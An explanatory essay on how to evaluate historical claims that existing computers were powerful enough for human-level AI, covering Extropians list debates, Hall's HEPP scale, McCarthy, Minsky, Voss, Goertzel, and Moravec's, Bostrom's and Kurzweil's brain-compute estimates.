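# How to judge claims that existing computers are already powerful enough for human-level AI

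## What does it mean to say that computers are already powerful enough for human-level AI?

A human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Since at least the 1990s, some researchers, entrepreneurs and hobbyists have made the hardware claim, which is that the computers of their own day could already run such an AI and only the program was missing. If they are right, nobody has to wait for faster chips, and one clever idea could produce human-level AI at any time. People often made the claim around the turn of the century on internet mailing lists such as Extropians, where programmers, scientists and amateurs argued about future technology. They usually stated it in a sentence or two that could mean several things, some billions of times more demanding than others.

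### Counting what a computer does

A computer works through simple steps, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and the crudest measure of its power is how many steps it performs each second. The roboticist Hans Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. More recent writers count in FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) defines these operations as additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions of numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" means a total number of operations rather than a rate. An instruction and a floating point operation involve different amounts of work, so any conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s is rough. But the figures in this debate differ so much that people mostly compare them in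 orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. A million MIPS is 10^12 instructions per second, and 100 million MIPS is 10^14, two orders of magnitude more.

Computers also keep getting faster for the same money. People loosely call this Moore's law, after the engineer Gordon Moore, who noticed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that computer power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Ten doublings multiply power by about a thousand, so at the late-1990s pace, someone who underestimates the power needed by that factor gets the date wrong by only ten years. This is one reason people accept such rough estimates.

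A computer needs enough memory as well as enough speed. Moravec's rule of thumb was that a useful machine has about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, enough that it takes a second to run through its whole memory once. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy of the simulated brain at every time step. Carlsmith therefore warns against inferring from a FLOP/s figure which actual computers could do the job. Processing power also doesn't measure intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected a critic on this point in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, explaining that he used processing power only to estimate what hardware human thinking would need.

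Running compute is the computing power needed to operate a finished AI system, and training compute is the total computation used to produce it. Most modern AI systems learn from data, which takes far more computation than using them afterwards. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOP per image but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer can therefore be powerful enough to run a system but far too weak to train it.

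### A program that exists and a program someone can find

At its weakest, the claim that "the hardware is already here" means that some possible program would make a present-day computer do what a person does, even if nobody ever writes it.

The evidence for this weak reading comes mostly from the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of a certain number of operations per second, that number must be enough for human-level intelligence. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. Counting its bricks shows that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not how few would be. So a brain-based figure above what current machines offer does not refute the claim, because a program that works very differently from the brain might need less. Refuting it would require a proof that no program could do the job on those machines, and studying the brain does not supply one.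 Because the claim is so hard to refute, it should not impress anyone much.

John Clark (1999) argued in *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, a post to the Extropians list, that modern hardware was "probably adequate" for a "seed" that could grow up like a newborn baby. He started from a human genome of 6 billion base pairs, or 1.5 gigabytes, threw out 80 percent as junk, and assumed that a tenth of the rest had to do with intelligence. That left 30 megabytes, which he took as the longest description the seed would need. The arithmetic is fine, but a program's length doesn't limit how much computation it does, and a few lines of code can keep a supercomputer busy for a century. Another list member, CurtAdams (1999), made nearly this objection in reply. He said that DNA is a blueprint for the hardware that does the computing, not the hardware itself, and that people who can't test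 a blueprint will have a hard time telling whether it is any good.

Clark admitted, "I have no idea how to actually build the damn thing." A stronger reading of the claim is that people could find the program with the knowledge and tools they have. Chess shows how much the two readings can differ. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 essay, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a 486, an ordinary PC processor from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, concludes that with Stockfish nobody would have needed a supercomputer in 1997, although the test allowed Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, almost unheard of on a 486 at the time. So in 1994 existing hardware was already powerful enough for champion-level chess, but nobody could use it that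 way. Programmers needed many more years, and much faster machines to test their ideas on, before they had the program.

Whether people can find a program for human-level AI has to be judged from the state of the field, because neuron counts are no evidence either way. The relevant questions are whether anyone has working pieces, whether the pieces improve when people work on them, and whether theory helps researchers decide what to try next. Some of the enthusiasts understood this. In January 1999 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Anders Sandberg (1999) in *Re: Paths to Uploading*, agreed that software was the harder problem, and that by the time a self-improving AI worked, the available hardware would be well past the human level.

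### Which machine? The thread of February 1999

The claim also changes with the computer the speaker has in mind. A home PC of the late 1990s managed some hundreds of MIPS, a few times 10^8 instructions per second. Moravec put the best supercomputers of 1998 at a few million MIPS, a few times 10^12. As for every machine on Earth, Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, arrived at 2.25 × 10^16 instructions per second in 1993 and 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000, which suggests a little under 10^18 in early 1999. From one PC to the whole planet is more than nine orders of magnitude. (The planet has moved on since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, counts the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, that is over 10^22 from AI chips alone.)

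In *Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, Jeff Davis (1999) asked the Extropians mailing list whether anyone could build a self-enhancing AI with the machines of the day. "SI" stands for superintelligence, which Billy Brown (1999) described on the list as a mind running on hardware vastly more powerful than the human brain. Davis set aside software, electricity and money, and asked whether enough memory and processors would fit into a small enough space that signal delays between them wouldn't slow the whole machine down. He pictured a disk, half hardware and half coolant channels, with a thousand times as many synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) as the brain, firing a thousand times as fast, which would give it the processing power of about a million brains.

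Brown (1999), in *RE: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, answered by counting simulated neurons. He started with the fastest neural-network machine he knew of, the CAM-Brain Machine, which could simulate 37 million simplified neurons at roughly human speed. He proposed putting two in a cabinet and linking a hundred cabinets by fibre-optic cable, and gave the total as about 10^9 neurons, though his figures multiply to 7.4 × 10^9. He thought a couple of years' work on a special network could raise this to 10^12, for several billion dollars. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each of which probably does much more than a simplified one. He therefore concluded that a few billion dollars would buy hardware roughly equal to one brain, and that Davis's superintelligence was well out of reach.

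Yudkowsky (1999) replied to Davis the same day that, in the literal sense, the answer was yes. Given all the hardware on the planet and enough time to write the software, he bet he could run something that would improve itself to the point of inventing new hardware before it ran out of room. Realistically, he wrote, this would take serious advances in the internet. The best thing he had seen so far was Beowulf, a way of joining ordinary PCs into one parallel computer, and he imagined a "super-Beowulf" that would do the same across a large part of the internet. He dated a self-improving AI to 2020 at the earliest on one supercomputer and 2010 on a Beowulf cluster, and thought it was already possible on a super-Beowulf if the software existed.

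This statement is much narrower than a plain yes. He proposed to run a "seed AI", which he defines in the same message as "Something a lot dumber than human" that can enhance itself. So even the confident part of his answer is only that the computers of 1999 could run something below human level, which would then improve itself. For a single supercomputer, which is what most people would picture, his answer was no, not for at least 21 years. If those dates are about raw speed, as the clause about missing software suggests, they imply a shortfall of more than a thousandfold if computers double in power every two years, and of two millionfold if they double every year. Moravec, who was estimating the needs of a whole human mind, thought the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of what was needed.

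The claim about the whole planet's computers also needs care. Their total power, near 10^18, is thousands of times what Moravec thought a brain needed, but Hilbert and López include graphics chips and the controllers inside cars and microwave ovens, and general-purpose computers were a shrinking share of the whole. The connections between computers were a bigger problem. Each of Brown's modules had to exchange 400 megabytes a second with its neighbours, and a home modem in 1999 carried about seven kilobytes. Yudkowsky recognised the problem and wrote that his scheme would work only if the early AI turned out to be better than people at writing software for such a scattered machine, which he thought not too implausible. He may be right, but then the hardware is enough only if the AI first solves a programming problem that its makers can't.

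He does not give a number of operations per second anywhere in the message, so a reader cannot recompute the dates.

### How slow is too slow? The exchange of April 2000

Fourteen months later, the list discussed computer speed. Mike Linksvayer had attended a Stanford symposium where someone asked Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil whether AI software from a century in the future would run on present computers. Both seemed to think it wouldn't, because present computers lacked the storage and power. In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, Linksvayer (2000) could accept the point about storage, but he asked why running an intelligent program on a very slow machine wouldn't just produce a very slow intelligence.

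Brown (2000) replied in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium* that in theory you would have human-level AI, but asked what good it would be if it ran a million times slower than a person. Brown thought a human equivalent would need 10^15 FLOP/s to run in real time. A millionth of that is 10^9 FLOP/s, about what a fast desktop PC could do in 2000, so the dispute was in effect about whether one PC was enough.

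Yudkowsky (2000) argued that an AI would be very useful even if it ran slowly. It could still rewrite its own source code. It could run much faster on next year's hardware, or persuade IBM to pay for more of this year's hardware. Its makers would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence. They could also put the program on a CD and give it to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler to run on the first nanocomputer.

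Brown (2000) replied that he would agree if the system ran one or two orders of magnitude slower than a human. At six orders of magnitude, he wrote, a ten-minute conversation would take almost 20 years, and it would take decades just to find out whether the system was human-equivalent. Even for a research tool, he set the limit at two or three orders of magnitude. Beyond that, he thought it better to work on something more tractable and wait for faster machines.

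The arithmetic is correct, since ten million minutes is 19 years. At that speed the AI couldn't usefully rewrite itself, because a week's programming would take about 19,000 years. Yudkowsky's point about next year's hardware is stronger. If you moved the program to a new machine every year, and machines doubled in speed every year, the ten-minute conversation would be over in a little more than four years. But faster machines, more machines and Drexler's nanocomputer are all ways of moving the program off the hardware that was supposed to be enough. Brown's remark about testing also weakens the claim that the makers would know they had succeeded, because for years they would have very little evidence. Someone who says a PC is enough, but means at a millionth of human speed, ought to state that speed.

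In the same messages, Linksvayer and Brown discuss how much computation it takes to develop a program. By Linksvayer's admittedly fuzzy account, the computer scientist John Koza had told the symposium that he needed 10^15 operations, or months on a standard PC, to breed a program by trial and selection that modelled perhaps a second's worth of human perception. Brown replied that this was no great obstacle, since a 10^15 FLOP/s machine was already under construction. But Koza's figure was the total number of operations used to search for a program, while Brown's was the number a machine could perform each second.

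A few lines later, Brown did distinguish between running a human equivalent and evolving one. He estimated that running one would take 10^15 FLOP/s, while evolving one would probably take years on a machine of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP/s, because hundreds or thousands of candidate programs would have to run side by side. Even one year at those rates comes to between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^26 operations. Linksvayer had objected that this extra computation hardly matters, since anyone can copy a program once it has learned its job. Robert Bradbury (2000), in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*, agreed, arguing that the materials for a brain cost a few dollars, that training makes it expensive, and that copies would make intelligence very cheap. Copying does make later copies cheap, but someone has to develop the first program before anyone can copy it. A person who claims that existing hardware is enough to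 develop human-level AI therefore needs evidence about how much computation learning takes, as well as how much it takes to run a brain. Companies now have to budget for both. OpenAI uses its chips for research and training and for serving around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

### What to ask for

Once a speaker has specified the machine, its speed, and whether the program must also be found and trained on it, a listener can ask for three kinds of support. The first is expertise that makes the speaker's opinion worth having even without an argument. The second is a first-principles estimate, calculated from physical or biological quantities. The third is an independent cross-check, a second estimate of the same quantity by a method that would not go wrong in the same way. Yudkowsky supported his dates only with his own judgement. Brown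 showed his count, so anyone on the list could redo it. But he counted simplified neurons and said that real ones probably do a lot more, so a second count of the same simplified neurons would not have helped him much.

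## Who said in the early 2000s that the hardware already existed, and on what grounds?

The hardware claim also had supporters who were much better known than the regulars of the Extropians list. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI in the 1950s, thought computers were already fast enough. So did Peter Voss, whose company was trying to build an AGI, and J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about nanotechnology and AI. Ben Goertzel, who ran a company like Voss's, said little about hardware, but some of the dates he gave for AGI left only a few years for hardware to improve. Of the five, only Hall compared a figure for operations per second with the computing power a buyer could get for the money. He also drew up a scale of computing power, which makes it easier to see how far apart the others were.

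### Hall's scale

Hall rated brains and machines by the exponent of ten in their operations per second, so a rating of 11 means 10^11 operations per second. He used the scale in his 2007 book *Beyond AI* and repeated the passage two years later in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*. HEPP stands for "human equivalent processing power", the processing power an AI would need to be as capable as a person.

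| Rating | What Hall put there |
|---|---|
| −2 | A person calculating with pencil and paper |
| 3.7 | ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s |
| 5.5 | A classic Macintosh |
| 8 | The Cray-1 supercomputer, about 1977 |
| 9 | The processing inside the retina of one eye, on Moravec's estimate |
| 11 | A top-end PC of 2007, and the "Minsky HEPP" |
| 12.5 | Deep Blue, counting only its work on chess |
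| 13.5 | The "Moravec HEPP" |
| 14 and up | A $30 million IBM Blue Gene supercomputer |
| 15 | IBM's Roadrunner, then still on the drawing board |
| 16 | The "Kurzweil HEPP" |

Kurzweil's figure is based on the assumption that an AI must simulate the brain's neurons, and Moravec's on the assumption that programs can do some things more efficiently than the brain does. Hall based the Minsky HEPP instead on Minsky's opinion. He reported that Minsky "keeps insisting" that present processing power is adequate for AI, and for simplicity he set the figure at the power of a top-end PC of the day, 10^11 operations per second. Minsky did not estimate this number himself, and it can't be evidence that he was right, because Hall chose it by assuming that he was. Had Hall done the same in 2000, he would have written something like 10^9.

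The lowest and highest HEPP estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. Hall estimated that computers gain 2.5 orders of magnitude in power per decade at the same price, so the same budget would buy the highest estimate twenty years after the lowest.

### McCarthy and the computers of 1977

McCarthy (2007) made the boldest claim. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer page for laymen, he wrote that in his opinion the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He revised the page in November 2007, so he meant the machines of about 1977. He didn't say which ones, but even if he was thinking of the Cray-1, he was implying that about 10^8 operations per second would be enough. That is a thousandth of the speed of Hall's PC and a tenth of what Moravec thought a single retina needed.

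McCarthy's reason was that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would let it do the task efficiently. He gave the example of chess, where people divide a position into parts, analyse each part, and then consider how the parts affect one another. Chess programs treated the board as a whole and made up for this with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in the case of Deep Blue. McCarthy expected that once researchers understood what people do, they could write human-level chess programs that needed far less computation.

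McCarthy had a point about chess, since Stockfish can match Deep Blue on a 1994 PC if it has enough memory. But chess is one narrow task, and no evidence could count against his argument as a general rule. Even if some ability really did need enormous amounts of computation, he would have taken each program that used that much as another sign that its programmers had missed something. He also wrote on the same page that researchers could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures to call intelligent. Without that, it is hard to see how anyone could know how fast a machine must be to run them.

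McCarthy did not conclude that human-level AI was near. He wrote that most researchers believed new fundamental ideas were needed, and so nobody could predict the date. In slides for a talk in March 2004, McCarthy (2004) estimated the time remaining as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also said that more of the same, such as another factor of 1,000 in computer speed or bigger neural nets, would not be enough. He wanted programs that could take in new facts without a redesign, infer the reality behind appearances, and observe their own mental states. If the missing ideas are the bottleneck, fast hardware removes one obstacle but does not make the date easier to predict.

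### Why Minsky could think the hardware adequate and AI far off

Minsky's forecasts for AI got longer even as computers sped up. According to American Heritage (2001), in 1967 he expected people to substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. Ireson-Paine, in *Consciousness is not a Window*, quotes a conversation from Stewart Brand's 1987 book *The Media Lab* in which Minsky expected machines to catch up with people in 100 to 500 years. The longer forecasts make sense if he thought something other than speed was holding AI back.

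Minsky thought that programs lacked common sense. In January 2007 he told Discover magazine that people solve problems by drawing on perhaps 50 million little anecdotes or facts, using some unknown system to find the five or ten that seem most relevant. He knew of only three or four people who were studying this. He thought most of the field was working on neural networks, statistics, genetic algorithms or logic, which were all too simple to get very far on their own. He also wrote in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* that a mind needs several ways of representing the same thing, so that when one fails it can switch to another.

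Minsky didn't turn this picture into a hardware estimate, but one might go as follows. If each of the 50 million items takes up a kilobyte, they need 50 gigabytes in total, which an ordinary hard disk of 2007 could hold. If comparing one item with the present situation takes a thousand operations, searching all of them takes 5 × 10^10 operations, or half a second on Hall's top-end PC. But if each comparison takes a billion operations, the same search takes almost six days. Whether a PC is enough therefore depends on the search method, which nobody knew.

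In the interview, Minsky also gave a timescale much shorter than centuries. He said that with five good programmers he could probably build the machine described in his book *The Emotion Machine* in three to five years. He may have meant only the architecture, a program that switches between different ways of thinking, and not a finished mind with all its knowledge. He also said he couldn't get research support for anything so different. On either timescale, he mainly needed people and money rather than faster chips.

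A year later, Minsky (2008) was still complaining, in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, that no program could tell a dog from a cat or answer questions that four-year-olds can. The handout is named after the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, had discussed the same puzzle at a party for HAL's fictional birthday. In *HAL Isn't Here?*, Wolfram (1997) expected most people to blame slow technology, but he thought HAL's absence was "basically just an accident" that could have gone either way. Unlike Wolfram, Minsky named what was missing, which gives other people something to look for.

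### Voss, Goertzel and the right design

In August 2002, Voss wrote in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) that existing hardware and software were adequate for engineering practical AGI systems "given the right design". He specified that design and was trying to sell it. His company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., was testing a prototype on one conventional PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. The prototype could process several complex patterns per second against a database of more than a million stored features. On Hall's scale, such a PC rates between 9 and 10, not much above Moravec's figure for the retina.

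But Voss used "AGI" to mean a system with the general ability to learn anything, not a human-level machine. He thought that animals such as dogs have this ability to a degree. His paper is mostly about roughly animal-level abilities, and he admitted that the near-term work barely approached the cognition of higher animals. Towards the end he wrote that it would take "very substantial resources" to scale the system up to human-level storage and processing capacity. He believed that a PC could show that the design works, though a reader who stops after the introduction will think he meant that a PC could match a person.

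He thought the rest would follow because genetics, the timetable of evolution and the development of children all suggested to him that human thought needs only modest structural improvements on animal thought. He also thought engineers could ignore much of what evolution had done, as they had when they built planes without flapping wings, and could leave out most of the senses, since Helen Keller became highly intelligent without sight or hearing. These are reasons to expect a simple design, but they don't show how much computation it needs, because a small change in structure may help only when the structure is much larger. Outsiders also couldn't check his design, because he left out some of the algorithms as company property.

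Voss also had to explain why nobody had already built human-level AI. In what he called a caricature, 80 percent of AI researchers don't believe in general intelligence, 80 percent of the rest don't believe that human-level AI is possible at all or any time soon, 80 percent of those left work on something narrower, and 80 percent of the remainder have a poor conceptual framework. That leaves one researcher in 625. If he was roughly right, hardly anyone had tried his approach, so the failure of AI up to 2002 was weak evidence against it, though not evidence for it.

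He did think that hardware could hold a project back. In a survey of other work, written with the AI researcher Shane Legg, he described a similar system that Valeriy Nenov and Michael Dyer had built at UCLA by 1994 on the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer. He thought that limited hardware had probably hampered it severely. McCarthy believed that ordinary progress in chips had already made computers fast enough by 1977, so the two men can't both have been right unless the UCLA design was very inefficient.

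Voss (2006) maintained that no fundamental technology still needed inventing and that AGI would arrive in less than ten years. His company projected three to six years, or between 2009 and 2012. In a 2007 talk recorded in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he said it would take less than ten years and probably less than five, because other researchers were taking needlessly hard routes and shortcuts probably existed. He offered no count of operations to support any of these dates, which depend on his view of his own design.

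Goertzel (2007) attached more conditions. In a talk published in early 2007, he guessed that copying the brain would take until about 2040, because neuroscientists didn't understand its higher functions at all. He thought powerful AGI was quite possible by 2020 with computer-science methods and a concerted, funded effort, though he admitted the date would sound arbitrary. He said his own system, Novamente, could reach that goal in five years if it got enough money and everything went right. His team had by then written perhaps 40 percent of it, had three people working on it full time, and was teaching a simulated robot to play fetch.

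He did not say how fast a computer Novamente would need. If computers improve a thousandfold per decade, the rate Hall assumed in 2006, they become about 30 times faster in five years and about 8,000 times faster by 2020, so only the five-year forecast is close to a claim about existing machines.

The conditions also make it hard to tell whether Goertzel was wrong. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at a 2009 conference he recalled a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said he now had seven years left, though the original ten had applied only if people really tried. He had said in 2007 that nobody was funding a concerted effort, so it isn't clear why he counted the years since the talk against the ten.

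Voss and Legg thought that Novamente's hard-coded reasoning would bring back the old problems of classical AI. Both entrepreneurs thought the right design was what mattered, but they disagreed about what that design was.

### Testing Hall's "viable now"

Readers have to take less on trust from Hall (2006), who published his numbers in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*. His upper estimate of what a human-equivalent machine needs was 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations per second), taken from Kurzweil. His lower estimate was 10 teraops, based on estimates such as Moravec's. He then set out how much computing power Moore's law would provide at two prices.

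| Year | $1,000 machine (teraops) | $1 million machine (teraops) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

He argued that only the last column mattered, because a company would pay a million dollars for a good decision-maker. He concluded that "sophisticated algorithmic AI is viable now" and that only the knowledge of how to program it was missing.

Hall gave no entry for 2006, but it can be calculated from his curve. A thousandfold increase per decade is a factor of about 63 in six years, so the million-dollar machine has about 60 teraops in 2006. That is six times the lower end of his range but less than a hundredth of the upper end, which his curve doesn't reach until 2013. The $1,000 machine has 0.06 teraops in 2006, about 160 times too little even for the lower end. Moravec's 1998 figure was 100 million MIPS, or about 100 teraops, which the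 million-dollar machine reaches only in the second half of 2006. On Hall's own numbers, "viable now" is therefore true only if the buyer has a million dollars and the computing power required is near the bottom of the range.

Hall restricted the claim to "sophisticated algorithmic AI", which replaces parts of the brain with cleverer programs. He expected brute-force AI, which simulates the brain in detail, to become viable on a $1,000 machine in the 2020s. The algorithmic kind needs less computing power, but its programmers need to know more because they have to find the shortcuts. Hall overlooked this when he treated programming as the "only" thing left to learn.

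The million-dollar machine itself is also in some doubt. Hall's last column is the $1,000 column multiplied by a thousand, as if a thousand PCs made one computer a thousand times as powerful. In his book a year later, the $30 million Blue Gene rates "upwards of 14". At exactly 14, or 100 teraops, a million dollars' worth comes to a little over 3 teraops, a third of the lowest requirement. A real Blue Gene was somewhat faster than that, but it would have needed 300 teraops to bring a million dollars' worth up to 10 teraops. Presumably part of the difference is the price of connecting the processors so that they can work on one problem. Hall doesn't mention memory either. By Moravec's rule of a megabyte per MIPS, a 60-teraops machine should have about 60 terabytes.

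By 2009 graphics chips had made up some of the shortfall, offering a couple of teraflops for roughly $500. Hall wrote for the Foresight Institute that he had not expected a $1,000 machine at Moravec's level until around 2020. At roughly $500 a card, a Moravec HEPP of about 32 teraops cost some $8,000, plus the cost of connecting 16 graphics cards. Hall said he'd be happy to try to implement an AI on such a machine, as far as raw speed was concerned. A million dollars' worth of the same chips would have provided only 4,000 teraops, less than half of Kurzweil's figure.

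### Who calculated and who didn't

Hall borrowed both ends of his range, and they could be wrong, but a reader can replace any of his numbers and see how that affects the conclusion. The other claimants offered no calculation to test this way. Their confidence came from their beliefs about program design, so judging it requires knowing whether those beliefs were right.

| Claimant | Machine | Operations per second | Grounds |
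|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave a calculation** | | | |
| Hall, 2006 | A $1 million computer of 2006 | Needs 10^13 to 10^16; has about 6 × 10^13 on his curve | Moravec's and Kurzweil's brain figures, set against the price of computing |
| Hall, 2009 | A home-built computer with graphics chips | Needs about 3 × 10^13; gets about 2 × 10^12 per $500 | Moravec's figure, set against the price of graphics chips |
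| **Gave a conviction about program design** | | | |
| Wolfram, 1997 | Not stated | None given | The absence of thinking machines is an accident, not a result of slow technology |
| Voss, 2002 | A 2 GHz PC for the prototype, much more for human level | None given | The right design is simple, and human thought is a modest step up from animal thought |
| Minsky, as Hall reported him in 2007 | Present-day computers | None given; 10^11 is Hall's label | Programs lack common sense and varied ways of thinking |
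| Goertzel, 2007 | Not stated | None given | His own design would work with enough funding |
| McCarthy, 2007 | Computers of about 1977 | None given; about 10^8 if he meant a Cray-1 | Heavy computation is a sign that programmers lack understanding |

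## How is the computing power of a brain estimated from first principles?

In July 1999 Paul Hughes told the Extropians list that nobody could say how much computing power a human-level AI needs, because no one had built or even designed one. He thought any such figure was absurd "to the point of self-contradiction". Yudkowsky answered that he had designed one, and so had "some kind of vague idea" of what it would take. Hughes had read the design and thought it proved nothing until it ran. Yudkowsky agreed that he would know much more once the first version had failed. But the hardware a programmer expects affects how he designs the software, so Yudkowsky had to guess beforehand, and he guessed 10^17 operations per second on ordinary processors.

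Guessing before you build isn't absurd, and engineers do it all the time. But Yudkowsky didn't show his working in his message, so a reader couldn't tell whether 10^17 was a better guess than 10^12. People who start from the brain have a better answer to Hughes, because one working example of human-level intelligence already exists and neuroscientists have counted many of its parts. They still have to decide how many computer operations each part should count as, which is hard. One approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, is to find a piece of the brain whose job a program can already do, see how much computation the program needs, and scale that up to the whole brain. His mechanistic method is to count neurons, synapses and signals, and allow a certain number of operations for each.

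### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec used the functional method to get his estimate of 100 million MIPS. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and programs in his own field, robot vision, did similar work.

The retina sends its results to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating that the light there differs from place to place (an edge) or from moment to moment (a motion). Moravec therefore credited the retina with a million edge and motion detections per image, and he thought it processed about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. So the retina's work comes to

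10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He then assumed that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The figure of a million fibres is the most certain of these numbers, and the rate of ten images a second is less certain. Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) had already made nearly the same calculation. It also used 100 additions per detection, but it assumed 100 detections a second from each fibre rather than ten, so its estimate of the retina's computing power was ten times Moravec's.

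The last step, scaling from retina to brain, is the weakest, and even the volumes are rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it covered a full square centimetre, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be only 30,000 times as large. His brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 requires a retina of about a third of a square centimetre. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he scaled by weight instead, at 50,000 MIPS per gram, and called the result "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". A 1,500-gram brain would then need 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to almost 100 million.

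The estimate changes much more if you scale by the number of neurons instead of by volume. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so by that measure a brain equals 1,000 retinas. If imitating one retina takes 1,000 MIPS, the brain needs one million MIPS, or 10^12 instructions per second. That is a hundredth of the 100 million MIPS that scaling by volume gives from the same retina figure.

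Anders Sandberg raised this objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas. He then wrote that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This is a slip, because if the brain is equivalent to fewer retinas than Moravec assumed, Moravec's figure is too large.

Moravec defended basing the estimate on brain volume. He argued that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should maximise the computation in each cubic millimetre of tissue, however many cells it contains. A big neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 small ones. His earlier figure, given in *The Universal Robot* and taken from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, was ten trillion operations per second (10^13). In *Robot Predictions Evolution*,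 he explained that he later switched from neuron count to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the figure rose to 100 trillion.

Volume is probably the better choice if most of the computing happens at synapses, because large neurons have more of them. But much of the brain's volume is white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, which a retina hardly needs. Scaling by volume treats these fibres as if they did as much computing as retinal tissue. The true multiplier could easily lie between 1,000 and 100,000.

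It is also unclear whether the retina is typical nerve tissue. Moravec thought that evolution might have packed more computation into it than into the rest of the brain, because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin enough to see through. That would make his estimate too high. Or the rest of the brain might be better arranged because it doesn't have to be transparent, which would make his estimate too low. Moravec had no measurement that would settle the question, and neither did Sandberg or Bostrom, who disagreed about it. Sandberg leaned towards too low, because the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network and the retina is a flat sheet. Bostrom leaned towards too high, because he thought evolution had probably optimised a simple job like finding edges more thoroughly than it had optimised abstract thought.

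### Counting synapses and signals

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the mechanistic method for his upper figure. He took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and assumed that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and carry about 5 bits apiece:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17.

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. The last factor is odd because it turns a count of signals into a count of bits, and he then treated each bit as an operation. Without that factor, the estimate is 5 × 10^16. He thought the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower, since large pools of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal distinguishable from noise.

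Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* multiplies three factors: 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he called "conservatively high". Bostrom's estimate of 2.5 × 10^17 is 12.5 times larger because he used five times as many connections and multiplied by five bits, but used half the rate (5 × 5 ÷ 2 = 12.5).

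In December 1999 Robert Bradbury gave a much lower estimate on the Extropians mailing list. Another member had written that IBM's planned Blue Gene computer, at 10^15 operations per second, would be only two orders of magnitude short of the brain. Bradbury replied that Moravec's figure was 10^14, and that the neocortex, which he thought was largely why people are smarter than animals, needed even less. He said it has 20 billion neurons that can each fire only 10 to 100 times a second, and put the total at 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second (the exact product is 2 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^12). He thought this began to explain why speech recognition worked on such slow computers.

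Bradbury's calculation leaves out synapses. He counted one operation each time a neuron fires, however many other neurons receive the signal. Multiplying by Bostrom's 5,000 synapses per neuron raises the estimate for the neocortex to between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second, which removes most of the disagreement. At 100 firings a second, Bostrom's estimate is 125,000 times Bradbury's. Synapses account for a factor of 5,000, Bostrom's 5 bits per signal for a factor of 5, and Bradbury's omission of neurons outside the neocortex for another factor of 5.

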